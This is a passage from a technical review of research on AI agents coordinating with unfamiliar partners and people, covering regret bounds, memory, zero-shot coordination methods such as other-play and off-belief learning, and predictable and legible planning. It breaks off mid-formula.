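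Some partners make regret unavoidable in an uninteresting way. Suppose one version of Bob cooperates, for a reward of 2 per round, as long as Alice takes only action A, but switches permanently to a safe option worth 1 if she ever takes action B. Another version does the same with A and B swapped. Alice can't tell which version she has met until she acts, and a wrong choice can't be undone, so the best she can guarantee is an average of 1.5 per round.

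Loftin and Oliehoek exclude such grudges by requiring Bob to be "open-ended". If Alice commits to one action forever, her long-run average payoff must reach a value that depends only on that action, whatever happened before. Bob may respond slowly, but no early mistake can permanently lower her average. Win-stay-lose-shift is not open-ended, despite its short memory. With a partner who cooperates from now on, it will cooperate forever if both players cooperated in the last round, but defect forever if it alone defected.

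Even with forgiving partners, the guarantee is impossible. The proof uses a version of the two-door game with *N* doors, in which a match is worth 1. For any learning method that Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob who causes her a regret of at least

½ × ((*N* − 2)/*N*)²,

less an arbitrarily small amount. This is about 0.06 for three doors and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches one half as the number of doors grows. For two doors the bound is zero, so the theorem leaves that case open.

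The argument depends on whether Alice ever stops exploring. Suppose there are ten doors and she eventually settles on one. Bob, who knows her method, chooses doors at random until she has almost certainly settled. At least one door had no more than a one-in-ten chance of being the one she settled on, and Bob makes that the good door. He then goes there whenever she chose it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. Alice has probably settled on another door, where she matches him one time in ten and sees no evidence that a different door would be better. Her expected average is at most about 0.2, although the good door would have earned her 1.

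Now suppose that she never stops exploring. She might try one door for 10 rounds, the next for 20 and the next for 40. Bob chooses at random throughout each trial and would start to match her in the next round if she stayed. She would average 1 in the long run by staying with any door, but she always leaves too early and averages about 0.1. If her method involves chance, Bob keeps choosing at random until she has very probably moved on. If chance also determines whether she ever settles, Bob uses whichever of these plans lowers her average more, which gives the weaker bound in the theorem.

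A real partner is unlikely to act like this Bob, who knows Alice's method in advance and uses it to avoid her in a game that rewards them for meeting. The theorem places no condition on his motives, so it rules out a guarantee that covers every forgiving partner, but we can learn little from it about typical ones. If Alice uses a learning method that may or may not settle, a computer may not even be able to carry out Bob's plan. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable method could succeed with all computable forgiving partners. Still, someone who tries an approach with an adaptive agent for a while without success can't conclude that it would never have worked.

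### Restrictions that might restore learning

Learning becomes possible again if Bob's reaction time has a limit. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner "flexible" if a trial of some fixed length gives a good estimate of an action's long-run value, whatever happened before the trial. Existing algorithms can then guarantee that Alice has no regret in the long run. Partners who react only to her last few actions, such as tit-for-tat, meet this condition. One algorithm also works if the reaction time grows more slowly than the fourth root of the game's length.

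The restriction excludes some ordinary learners. The frequency-counting follower in Karabag and colleagues' model is open-ended but not flexible. If Alice has gone left 100 times, this follower keeps going left until she has gone right more than 100 times. After 1,000 rounds on the left, it takes more than 1,000 on the right. Alice can easily cooperate with such a partner if she recognises them, because she only has to pick a door and stay there. But an algorithm with a fixed trial length may stop trying the right-hand door long before the follower switches.

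Loftin and Oliehoek prefer to restrict Bob's reasons for adapting. One proposal is that Bob uses the smallest finite-state machine that is a best response to his beliefs about Alice. If he is sure that she will always take her first action, a strategy that threatens to retreat when she takes her second is needlessly complicated, so he will play the action that pairs with her first. If he thinks she may take either action, the benefit of adapting can justify the extra states.

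Another proposal limits how many layers of reasoning Bob can apply. Players at the lowest level have fixed strategies, players one level up adapt to fixed strategies, and players at higher levels reason about partners who adapt. This could exclude the Bob used in the proof, whose behaviour is hard to justify as a response to any plausible Alice. Both proposals make Bob easier to infer because they give Alice some idea of why he changes. Loftin and Oliehoek leave finding learning methods with guarantees under either proposal to future work.

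### What memory buys

An agent with memory can reward cooperation and respond to defection. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) analyses how this affects cooperation in a population whose members play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A cooperator gives up some payoff to give the other player a benefit, and members occasionally adopt the strategies of more successful neighbours. The paper finds how large the benefit must be, relative to what the cooperator gives up, before members cooperate more than half the time.

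In a network where one-off encounters require a benefit of 10 times the cost, the formulas give lower thresholds for encounters that repeat endlessly without errors. The threshold is 3.4 times the cost for deterministic rules that react to the partner's last move, and 1.9 times for those that use both players' last moves. It falls further with longer memory. However, if encounters usually end after a few rounds, there is too little history for a long memory to be useful.

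Any error rate, however small, also removes the whole advantage of deterministic rules that react only to the partner's last move. For example, one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a series of retaliations that only another accident can end.

Sun and colleagues find that deterministic rules generally support cooperation better than stochastic ones and attribute this to their predictability. The model doesn't test that explanation, because its players never infer one another's rules. They follow their own and occasionally imitate a neighbour. The results also seem to include an exception. When errors occur, stochastic rules that react to the partner's last move lose their advantage gradually, while their deterministic counterparts lose it at once.

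Memory also helps a learning agent work out what its partner is doing. In Tessera and colleagues' Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and guess the others' actions, and they share a reward for correct guesses. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did in the previous step. Some agents had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, while others had memoryless networks.

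When all four agents learned together, both kinds scored close to the maximum, and so did agents that received no observations. They had settled on simple action patterns that needed no inference. Their scores fell by about half when agents with fixed policies replaced two of the four. For example, the recurrent agents' score fell from 9.97 to 4.80.

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two partners that followed the fixed action loops described above, with a random starting point in each episode. The recurrent agents learned to identify the loops and predict their partners. Memoryless agents did worse, and agents without observations failed. Memory was useful because the loops were hard to predict from a single observation but easy from several. In their Hanabi experiment, by contrast, memoryless agents did nearly as well as recurrent ones. Both could see the entire discard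 pile, which contains part of the game's history.

A recurrent agent can also learn what its partner is good at. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a version of *Overcooked* with simulated partners who differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could tell its partner which job to do. Across five kitchens, recurrent agents trained with varied partners outperformed both memoryless agents and recurrent agents trained with only one partner. The test partners had combinations of speeds that the agents had not met in training.

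To see what the agents remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the partner's two speeds from the agent's internal memory. At the start of an episode the classifiers did no better than chance, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They worked best when the agent could assign the jobs. When it couldn't, its memory held much less information about the partner's speeds. Halfway through another test, the researchers replaced a partner who was fast at one job with one who was fast at the other. The agents' output recovered after the change, and they reassigned the jobs accordingly.

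The partners in this experiment followed fixed policies and did not have to predict the agent. A human partner would receive instructions that depended on the agent's estimate of their speed, but couldn't see that estimate. After a slow start, they might get a different job from an equally able colleague and not know why. The experiments described later examine how people deal with adaptive agents.

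### Longer recall among language-model agents

A longer memory can reduce cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven openly available language models play four games in which individual and shared interests conflict, for up to 500 rounds. Each model played with copies of itself, and the researchers varied the number of past rounds it could see from 0 to 80. With no history, most models hardly cooperated in two of the games, and a short history usually helped. However, cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two rounds, but 21% when it could see 80. Some declines were slight, such as a fall from 38% to 35% for Mistral-7B in a game of trust. By the paper's count, cooperation stayed at 95% or more in the other ten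 combinations.

In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. All five models they tested this way became much more cooperative, so the length of the history did not itself cause the lower cooperation. A defection stays visible for two rounds to an agent that sees two rounds of history, and for 80 rounds to one that sees 80. When agents with short and long histories played together, those with long histories cooperated less.

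Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, the game where reasoning affected Llama-3.3-70B most, the model cooperated 100% of the time with an 80-round history when it gave only its decision and 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The models' reasoning also focused less on future benefits as the history grew. Further training on examples of forward-looking reasoning raised Mistral-7B's cooperation with an 80-round history by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game.

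Liu and colleagues measured cooperation and did not test whether a partner could forecast the agents' moves, but some of their results suggest that a long history makes forecasting harder. In the public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated at nearly the same rate in all three runs when it could see two rounds. When it could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, probably because early accidents had lasting effects. Two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma also have only 16 possible histories, while 80 rounds have about 10⁴⁸, so a partner will almost never have seen the agent respond to the same 80-round history before.

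## Simulations of strategies that do not depend on the partner

If an agent and its partner can't reliably infer each other's policies, designers can try to make the agent's success depend less on the partner. The agent can do the whole task alone, choose the strategy with the best worst-case outcome, or avoid conventions an unfamiliar partner couldn't guess. These approaches are easy to confuse, but they affect predictability differently.

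### Three kinds of independence

A self-sufficient agent carries out every step of the task itself, such as making and serving soups alone in *Overcooked*. Its choices need not depend on what its partner did earlier, so the partner has fewer situations to learn. If the agent also makes the same round every time, it soon becomes easy to anticipate. But until a human partner learns that the agent works alone, they will be wrong each time they leave an onion on the counter and expect the agent to pick it up.

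A worst-case strategy, which game theorists call maximin, earns the most against the least helpful partner. In the two-door game, an agent that always goes left may earn nothing, while one that tosses a coin averages one half whatever its partner does. The safest strategy there is also the hardest to predict. The opposite holds in a game from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). Two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 1 if either chooses the third. Otherwise, they earn 2 if their actions match and lose 2 if they don't. The worst-case strategy is always to choose the third action, which a partner who knows the rules can easily guess.

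A convention-free agent avoids rules that rest on an arbitrary choice, such as a red hint that means "play your second card". A partner who reasons about the game in the same way can anticipate its actions at the first meeting, but its score still depends heavily on that partner. In the ten-lever game, an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing if its partner pulls a different one. It could guarantee an average of about 0.099 by choosing at random with a slight preference for the 0.9 lever.

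### The price of working alone

Suppose a cook can make soup alone, which yields 6 whatever the partner does, or pass ingredients across the counter, which yields 10 if the partner plays their part and 2 if not. If the partner does so with probability *q*, passing earns

10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 8*q*

on average. This is more than 6 only if *q* is above 0.5. Working alone is both the self-sufficient and the worst-case strategy here, and it acts as insurance against a wrong prediction. It saves 4 points when the partner would have ignored the ingredients and costs 4 when the partner would have used them.

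An agent that could always predict its partner would pass when the partner was about to help and work alone otherwise, averaging 6 + 4*q* points per round. At *q* = 0.5, the average is 8, which is 2 points more than the agent would get from always passing or always working alone.

The partner's behaviour also depends on what they expect from the agent. People have little reason to wait at the counter for an agent that never passes anything. Suppose they help 40% of the time in the first five rounds, while they are getting used to an agent that always passes, and 90% of the time after that. Passing earns 0.8 points less than working alone in each of the first five rounds, or 4 less in total, but 3.2 more in each later round. Passing is ahead overall by the seventh round, but an agent that works alone from the start never learns this.

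### Other-play

Other-play, the training method that leads agents to the 0.9 lever, starts from a list of the game's symmetries. These are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the colours, which can be rearranged in 120 ways. At the start of each training game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player, so a card that looks red to one may look blue to the other. Both players then follow the same policy, each in their own version of the game, and the program adjusts the policy to raise their shared reward. In symbols, it maximises

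J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, φ is a random relabelling, and J is the expected reward. A rule that gives red a special meaning fails in most of these games, because the partner usually sees another colour. The policy that survives has to work under every relabelling.

In the two-door game, the only relabelling swaps left and right. A policy that goes left with probability *p* has an expected score of *p*² + (1 − *p*)² with an unswapped copy of itself and 2*p*(1 − *p*) with a swapped one. The average of the two is one half for every *p*. Other-play therefore does not favour a fixed door over a coin toss, although a returning partner can match a fixed door more easily.

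Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each version of their method. Ordinary self-play agents scored 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Training agents to also predict whether their own cards were playable, without other-play, gave a cross-play score of 17.65. Combining the two raised it to 22.07.

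Other-play does not remove every arbitrary rule. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this rule, because it is the same for every colour, but a stranger couldn't guess it. The method also discards useful signals that depend on labels. Two people may both take a green light to mean "go", but an agent trained with shuffled colours can't use that meaning.

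### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how an agent interprets its partner's moves, to remove the arbitrary rules that other-play leaves in place. At each turn, the agent assumes that all past moves came from a fixed starting policy, usually one that acts at random, and that everyone will follow the new policy from now on. A random player's hints give no information about the cards beyond their literal content, so if the partner points out a green card, the agent learns that the card is green but doesn't conclude that it is also playable. The agent still gives hints that its partner can use, because it expects sensible play in future.

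To train such an agent, the researchers first let random players play many games. A separate network learns from these games to guess the hidden cards based on what a player has seen. When the agent considers a move, the program draws a possible set of hidden cards from this network, simulates the move and the partner's reply, and updates the policy with the simulated reward. Once the policy stops changing, it can replace the random player as the assumed source of past moves, and the process starts again. The first round produces a level 1 agent. The second produces a level 2 agent, which assumes that past hints came from a partner who shares useful facts and so infers a little more from them.

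A small game shows what the level 1 agent gains and loses. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They earn 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, for half a point. Agents trained in self-play used the light. In cross-play, about half the pairs agreed on its meaning and earned 10 points, and the others lost 10. Level 1 off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points with one another every time.

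If Bob reads the light correctly with probability *c*, signalling earns 20*c* − 10 points on average, so removing the barrier is better unless *c* is above 0.75. Removing the barrier isn't safe in the worst case either, because the pair would lose 15 points if Bob still guessed wrong, while ending the game guarantees 1 point.

If players take turns, off-belief learning has only one solution for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of actions, so separate training runs should produce the same agent. This guarantee fails when players move at the same time. In the two-door game, which Hu and colleagues use as their example, the method may settle on either door. They suggest treating one player as moving first, unseen by the other. The second player then assumes that the first chose at random, so both doors look equally good. By the paper's formula, both players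 then choose each door with equal probability. All training runs would produce this policy, and every pair would score one half on average.

In two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with a program trained to imitate people's recorded games:

| | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
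| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. They scored about 3 points less in self-play than level 4 agents, which roughly indicates how much players gain by inferring more from hints. Other-play agents' scores varied much more with the partner than those of level 4 off-belief agents. Other-play agents scored 22.81 with a partner that, like them, used numbers to signal playable cards, but 4.05 with one that used colours. Level 4 off-belief agents scored 14.46 with the first partner and 21.78 with the second.

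Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning misses some features of human play. People try to discard cards as predictably as possible, and they can introduce conventions during a game. An agent that always attributes past moves to the same fixed policy cannot adopt a new convention from its partner.

### Later methods

*Other-play* needs the symmetries in advance, while the later *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) has agents discover them through learning. In its setting, messages take effort to send, and some meanings come up more often than others. Two strangers can therefore both work out that a message requiring little effort should carry a common meaning.

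Both players also need to know exactly what game they are playing, and to know that the other knows it. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and trains agents on many versions of a problem, giving each agent only an inaccurate description of the version it faces. The agents still learned to coordinate with new partners. This setup is closer to a human partner's situation, because a person rarely has the same description of a task as the agent's designers.

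In other cases, the game itself gives agents nothing to coordinate on. If two cooks face several identical pots, they can't work out which one to use just by ruling out arbitrary conventions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds shared attention as a signal, so that two agents can coordinate on what they are both attending to. This signal comes from the encounter itself and needs no prior agreement.

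### Random in training, deterministic in play

Forkel and colleagues found that a standard training method can produce compatible agents without a list of symmetries or a special model of the partner's past moves. Many training methods add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, so that agents keep exploring. Forkel and colleagues make this bonus much larger than usual.

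The three-action game shows why this can work. If both players choose all three actions equally often, the first two are worth 1/3 each and the third is worth 1. In ordinary training, one player may by chance choose the first action more often than the second. This makes the first action more rewarding for the other player, and the difference can grow until it becomes a convention. A large entropy bonus pulls the probabilities of the first two actions back together, so the third action remains the best. The agents stopped forming conventions once the entropy coefficient, which sets the size of the bonus, passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

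The resulting policy is often too random to play well, so after training the researchers make it deterministic by having the agent always take its most probable action.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every game has such a threshold, above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point. The proof assumes that each possible history has its own set of probabilities and that learning follows the exact gradient. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to the noisy gradient steps used in practice, but the researchers found an error in that part of the proof and now present the extension as a conjecture.

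Their Hanabi scores show how much the coefficient matters. The low coefficient is 0.01, and the high one is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. All scores are for the deterministic versions.

| Players | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| **3** | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
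| **4** | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| **5** | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 exceeds the previous best of 24.30, which a later version of off-belief learning achieved. In *Overcooked*, self-play and cross-play scores also converged as the coefficient rose. In some kitchens, the deterministic agents' cross-play scores were still improving at a coefficient of 0.5, although earlier studies had used at most 0.1. In Yokai, a cooperative game in which players group face-down cards from memory, the two scores met only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

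The method can also fail in very small games. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice can end the game for 1 point or remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. If she loses 3 points for removing the barrier, doing so is the better choice when Bob then names the animal correctly more than 70% of the time. If she loses 8 points, he has to be right more than 95% of the time. A Bob trained with a large entropy bonus is too erratic for that, so Alice learns to end the game. Making both policies deterministic after training doesn't help, because Alice's most probable action is already the wrong one.

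Another failure occurs when players earn 3 for matching on either of two actions and 2 for matching on a third. Strangers can agree only on the third. But when players choose all three about equally often, the third earns 2/3 on average and the others earn 1. Training therefore favours the first two equally, and players average 1.5 instead of the 2 they would earn by both choosing the third. Similarly, if players in the ten-lever game pull all levers about equally often, the 0.9 lever earns 0.09 and the others 0.1, so it becomes the least likely choice. High entropy prevents agents from settling on an arbitrary lever during training, but it doesn't lead them to the one that other-play finds.

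Other training settings also affect whether agents are compatible. In two-player Hanabi, with an entropy coefficient of 0.05, changing how much the agents relied on their own estimates of future reward lowered the cross-play score from 24.48 to 16.18 but barely changed the self-play score. Memoryless agents needed a higher entropy coefficient than agents with memory to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent that remembers only its latest observation has to put more information into each signal, which requires more specialised conventions. A partner has fewer situations to learn with a memoryless policy, but may find it harder to guess what the agent will do in each one.

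### How much joint work high scorers do

An agent can also score well with strangers because it hardly depends on them. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measures interdependence in *Overcooked* to find out how often this happens. The paper describes each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. Two actions are interdependent if one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action needs, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The handover is constructive if it contributes to the goal and the players aren't just passing the object back and forth.

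The researchers tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, trained with varied populations of simulated partners. They used one kitchen in which neither cook can make soup alone and another in which either can. In the second kitchen, they first paired the agents with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the counter. COLE earned a reward of 36 but averaged only 0.6 constructive handovers, compared with 4.4 if it had cooperated fully. It ignored 89% of the partner's attempts to cooperate, and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and earned nothing.

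Agents with similar scores could differ widely in how much they worked together. When paired with copies of themselves in the same kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP averaged 1.8.

Biswas and colleagues then tested the agents with a final sample of 31 people. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams with COLE had the highest average reward, 76, with 1.9 constructive handovers. The four agents ignored between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to cooperate there, and between 37% and 41% in the kitchen where cooperation was necessary. Reward and constructive handovers were strongly correlated where cooperation was necessary (0.81) and only weakly where it was optional (0.19). The first correlation is high partly because nobody can serve soup in that kitchen without a handover.

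A low count doesn't necessarily mean poor teamwork. Two cooks who each make their own soup may have divided the work sensibly, but the measure doesn't count staying out of each other's way. The ignored attempts are stronger evidence of poor teamwork because the partner had already put time into them, though they don't show whether the agents failed to recognise the offer or had learned that relying on a partner doesn't help. In preliminary training runs, a bonus for constructive handovers made them more frequent without a noticeable loss of task reward, so part of the problem may be that ordinary training doesn't reward them.

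### Varying the predictability of training partners

In *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024) suspected that an agent trained only with random partners might learn to do the task alone. They also expected an agent trained only with predictable partners to develop habits that fail with other partners. To avoid both problems, they trained the agent with partners of varying predictability.

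The researchers saved many versions of several agents as the agents learned *Overcooked* through self-play. An observer network predicted each version's next action and, in one variant, its intention. Smaller prediction errors gave a version a higher predictability score, and the researchers sorted the versions into bands by score. When the collection was full, they deleted the oldest version in the largest band to make room for a new one, which kept the collection varied and favoured more skilled players. They then trained a new agent with the versions in this collection as its partners.

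When paired with a program that imitated people, the new agent scored 277 in one kitchen and 114 in another, compared with 255 and 105 for the best of four other training methods. In a separate comparison, agents trained only with unpredictable partners did worst overall. Those trained only with skilled partners did worse with random partners than agents from the mixed collection did.

The unpredictable partners were agents at the start of their training, so they were also unskilled, and the comparison can't separate the effects of unpredictability and lack of skill. A skilled cook who switches between jobs at random would be a better test. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't measure whether training with random partners made agents work alone, though Biswas and colleagues' count of handovers could show this. Nguyen and colleagues used the observer network to score the training partners but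 did not report how predictable the new agent became.

### What tests between agents leave open

A method that scores higher in cross-play does not always score higher with human-like partners. In the Hanabi comparison, other-play agents scored higher in cross-play than level 1 off-belief agents, but 5 points lower with the agent that imitated human players. We therefore can't infer from Forkel and colleagues' near-perfect cross-play scores how well their agents would play with people.

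The imitation is also a limited substitute for a person because it copies moves from recorded games that people played with each other, not with agents of this kind. A person who meets an unfamiliar agent may change their approach after a misunderstanding, test what the agent does, or stop giving hints that it seems to ignore. Tests between agents also can't show whether people trust an agent or like working with it. The Hanabi experiments described later include people's ratings of other-play and off-belief agents.

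These studies infer coordination from scores and handovers, and none tested whether a person could predict the trained agent's next move. An agent that cooks without help can earn a high score even if its partner has no idea where it will go next. A person may also correctly predict that an agent will ignore the onion on the counter but be unable to do anything about it.

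## Agents designed to be easy to anticipate

A designer who wants predictable behaviour can reward the agent for it directly. The penalty on randomness in Karabag and colleagues' simulations is a crude way to do this, because it doesn't depend on what the partner expects. For a more precise reward, the designer needs a model of the person watching to calculate which actions that person would guess.

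### A reward for being guessed correctly

Lepers and colleagues build such a reward on the observer-aware Markov decision process, which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies a task's states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The observer-aware version adds an onlooker's beliefs about the agent, and the agent's reward can depend on those beliefs.

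The observer in this model knows the task and expects the agent to do it as efficiently as possible. In each state *s*, the observer works out which actions are best, picks one of them at random and bets that the agent will take it. If there are *n* best actions, the probability of betting on action *a*, written pred(*a* | *s*), is 1/*n* when *a* is one of them and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward for taking *a* is

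R(*s*, *a*) = pred(*a* | *s*) − 1,

which is minus the probability of a wrong bet. Over a whole trip, these rewards add up to minus the expected number of wrong guesses.

The computer first solves the original task to find the actions the observer would expect, and then finds the policy that causes the observer to make the fewest prediction errors. The observer's prediction depends only on the current state, so the second problem is also an ordinary Markov decision process and is about as hard as the first.

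The second step ignores the original rewards, but the agent still reaches its goal, because if it wandered forever, the observer would keep expecting progress and guessing wrong. This guarantee can fail if the observer predicts the agent's next position instead of its next action. Suppose an agent can leave its cell only by an action that works one time in ten. The observer expects it to try, and also expects it to be in the same cell afterwards. An agent that tries until it succeeds causes one wrong guess, when it finally moves, while an agent that never tries causes none. Adding a small penalty for every step solves the problem.

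### A corridor and a room

In this grid, a robot starts at S and has to reach G. Dots are free cells and # marks a wall.

```
. . . . G
. # # # .
. # . . .
. # . . .
S . . . .
```

The robot can go up and follow the corridor along the left and top edges, or go right and cross the 3×3 room. Both routes take eight steps, and there are six equally short ways to cross the room. All of these paths are equally good for a robot optimized only for efficiency.

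At S, the observer guesses wrong half the time whichever way the robot goes. Every later cell in the corridor has only one sensible action, so that route causes 0.5 errors on average. In the room, the observer must guess between up and right until the robot reaches the top or right-hand wall. A robot that goes straight along the bottom wall passes through two such cells, for a total of 1.5 errors on average. A robot that chooses at random between up and right causes 1.75. The predictable policy therefore takes the corridor.

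If the corridor were two steps longer, the observer would expect the robot to use the room and would always be wrong about a first step up. They would also be wrong about the second step half the time, because turning back would be as quick as going on. The corridor would then cause 1.5 errors and the room only 1, so the robot would cross the room. But crossing a 5×5 room would cause 2 errors, so the longer corridor would again be the better choice. In two of the seven mazes Lepers and colleagues tested, their robot took a detour like this, two steps longer than the shortest route.

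### How well people guessed

Lepers and colleagues tested the policy with 20 participants, who pressed an arrow key before each of the robot's moves to predict its direction, and analysed the results of 19. Each participant saw three robots. One chose at random among the actions on a shortest route. Another also took a shortest route but broke ties by a fixed order of preference, so it crossed rooms along the walls. The third followed the predictable policy. The table compares the average number of errors the model predicted with the number people made.

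| Robot | Largest maze, predicted | Largest maze, actual | Other six mazes, predicted | Other six mazes, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random shortest route** | 10.5 | 12.8 | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| **Fixed preference** | 10.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 7.1 |
| **Predictable policy** | 2.7 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 8.0 |

The predictable policy's advantage over the fixed preference came from the largest maze, which the researchers had designed so that knowing the robot's preferences would help little. In the other six mazes, people did slightly better with the fixed preference. They made about half as many errors as the model predicted, because the model doesn't account for people learning. The order of preference could change from one maze to the next, so participants may simply have learned that this robot tends to keep going straight.

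Participants responded fastest to the predictable robot, averaging 335 milliseconds per step, compared with 400 for the robot with a fixed preference and 499 for the random robot. Eleven of the 19 ranked the predictable robot easiest to anticipate. However, its first choice in a maze often surprised participants, and one wrong guess tended to lead to another because they had planned several moves ahead. Participants had no task of their own, so the experiment measured how well they could predict the robot, not how well they could work with it.

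### Revealing the goal

The predictable policy is meant for an observer who knows the agent's goal, while a legible policy is meant for one who doesn't. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) handles both in one framework, where the observer may be guessing the agent's goal, next action or next position. To make the agent legible, the framework reduces its reward more the further the observer is from being certain of its true goal. The framework also covers observers who see only part of the scene, so an agent may choose a route because the observer can see it there.

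Suppose the robot in the grid might instead be heading for the top-left corner, and the observer considers both targets equally likely. A robot bound for the corner would always start by going up, while one bound for G would do so half the time. If the robot's first step is up, the probability that the observer assigns to G falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If its first step is right, the observer is certain of G. A legible robot bound for G therefore crosses the room, where its individual steps are harder to guess, while the predictable robot takes the corridor. If legibility matters enough, the robot may go right even when the room route is longer, and that first step would surprise anyone who already knew its target.

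### What legibility costs

An agent that takes a detour to reveal its goal takes longer to reach it, but may save its team time. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested this with pairs of simulated agents that had to collect six food items together. The leader knew the order, and the follower had to infer the next item from the leader's movements. Some leaders acted as efficiently as possible, while others chose actions that made their true target seem most likely to an observer. The researchers ran 250 games with each kind of leader in each of seven grid sizes.

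Teams with a legible leader performed the task no worse on average than other teams. They finished significantly sooner in five of the seven grid sizes and at about the same time in the other two. In the 5×5 grid, for example, they needed 38 steps and the other teams needed 39. In grids of 10×10 and larger, their followers identified each target about 8 to 17 steps sooner.

The benefit was less consistent when the pairs had to catch seven fleeing prey. Legible teams needed about 90 steps instead of 113 in a 10×10 grid, but both kinds of team took equally long in larger grids. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that chases its target directly gives the prey less chance to cluster. In both tasks, the follower inferred the target with a Bayesian calculation much like the one the legible leader was trained to exploit, but a person might interpret the same movements differently.

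The cost to a single agent is easier to see in the results that Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, report. Their agent has one probabilistic model of how it acts and a second, with the same structure, of how an observer interprets its actions. The closer the two are, the better the observer should understand the agent. The legibility results come from an experiment based on the method in Persiani and Hellström's *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022), in which an agent moves through a tunnel with patches of four colours. It earns 1 point for each cell of its own colour and loses 10 if it hits an obstacle, which also ends the run. Training gives each action an estimated value, Q(*s*, *a*). The legible agent chooses the action with the highest

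Q(*s*, *a*) + α log P(own policy | *s*, *a*),

where P is the probability that the observer assigns to the agent's true policy after seeing the action, and α sets the weight of legibility. This adjustment requires no further training.

| α | Reward from own colour | Reward other colours would have earned | Tunnels completed | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
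| **0.5** | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| **1** | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| **5** | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

The agent became more legible by avoiding the other colours, and this only slightly reduced the reward from its own. A more serious drawback was that it hit more obstacles. Most of that increase came when α rose from 1 to 5, although legibility hardly improved. This is probably because policies for all four colours avoid obstacles, so avoiding one doesn't help the observer identify the agent's colour and counts little towards legibility. The observer in these tests used the agent's own value estimates, so the legibility figures may not apply to people.

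### Modelling what people infer

Models that assume efficient behaviour may wrongly predict what people infer. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) use data from people instead in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their main game, a person and an agent move around an 8×8 grid, where each can reach one star and one triangle. They score if both reach the same shape without colliding, but they can't discuss which to choose.

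The researchers first trained a neural network on the moves of people who had been told which shape to reach. On data from people it had not seen before, it predicted 79% of moves, compared with 45% for a model that assumed the shortest path. They then assumed that a person watching the agent treats it as another human player who pays no attention to them. After each move, this person updates their belief about the agent's goal *g* by Bayes' rule:

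belief in *g* ∝ prior belief in *g* × ∏ π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *g*),

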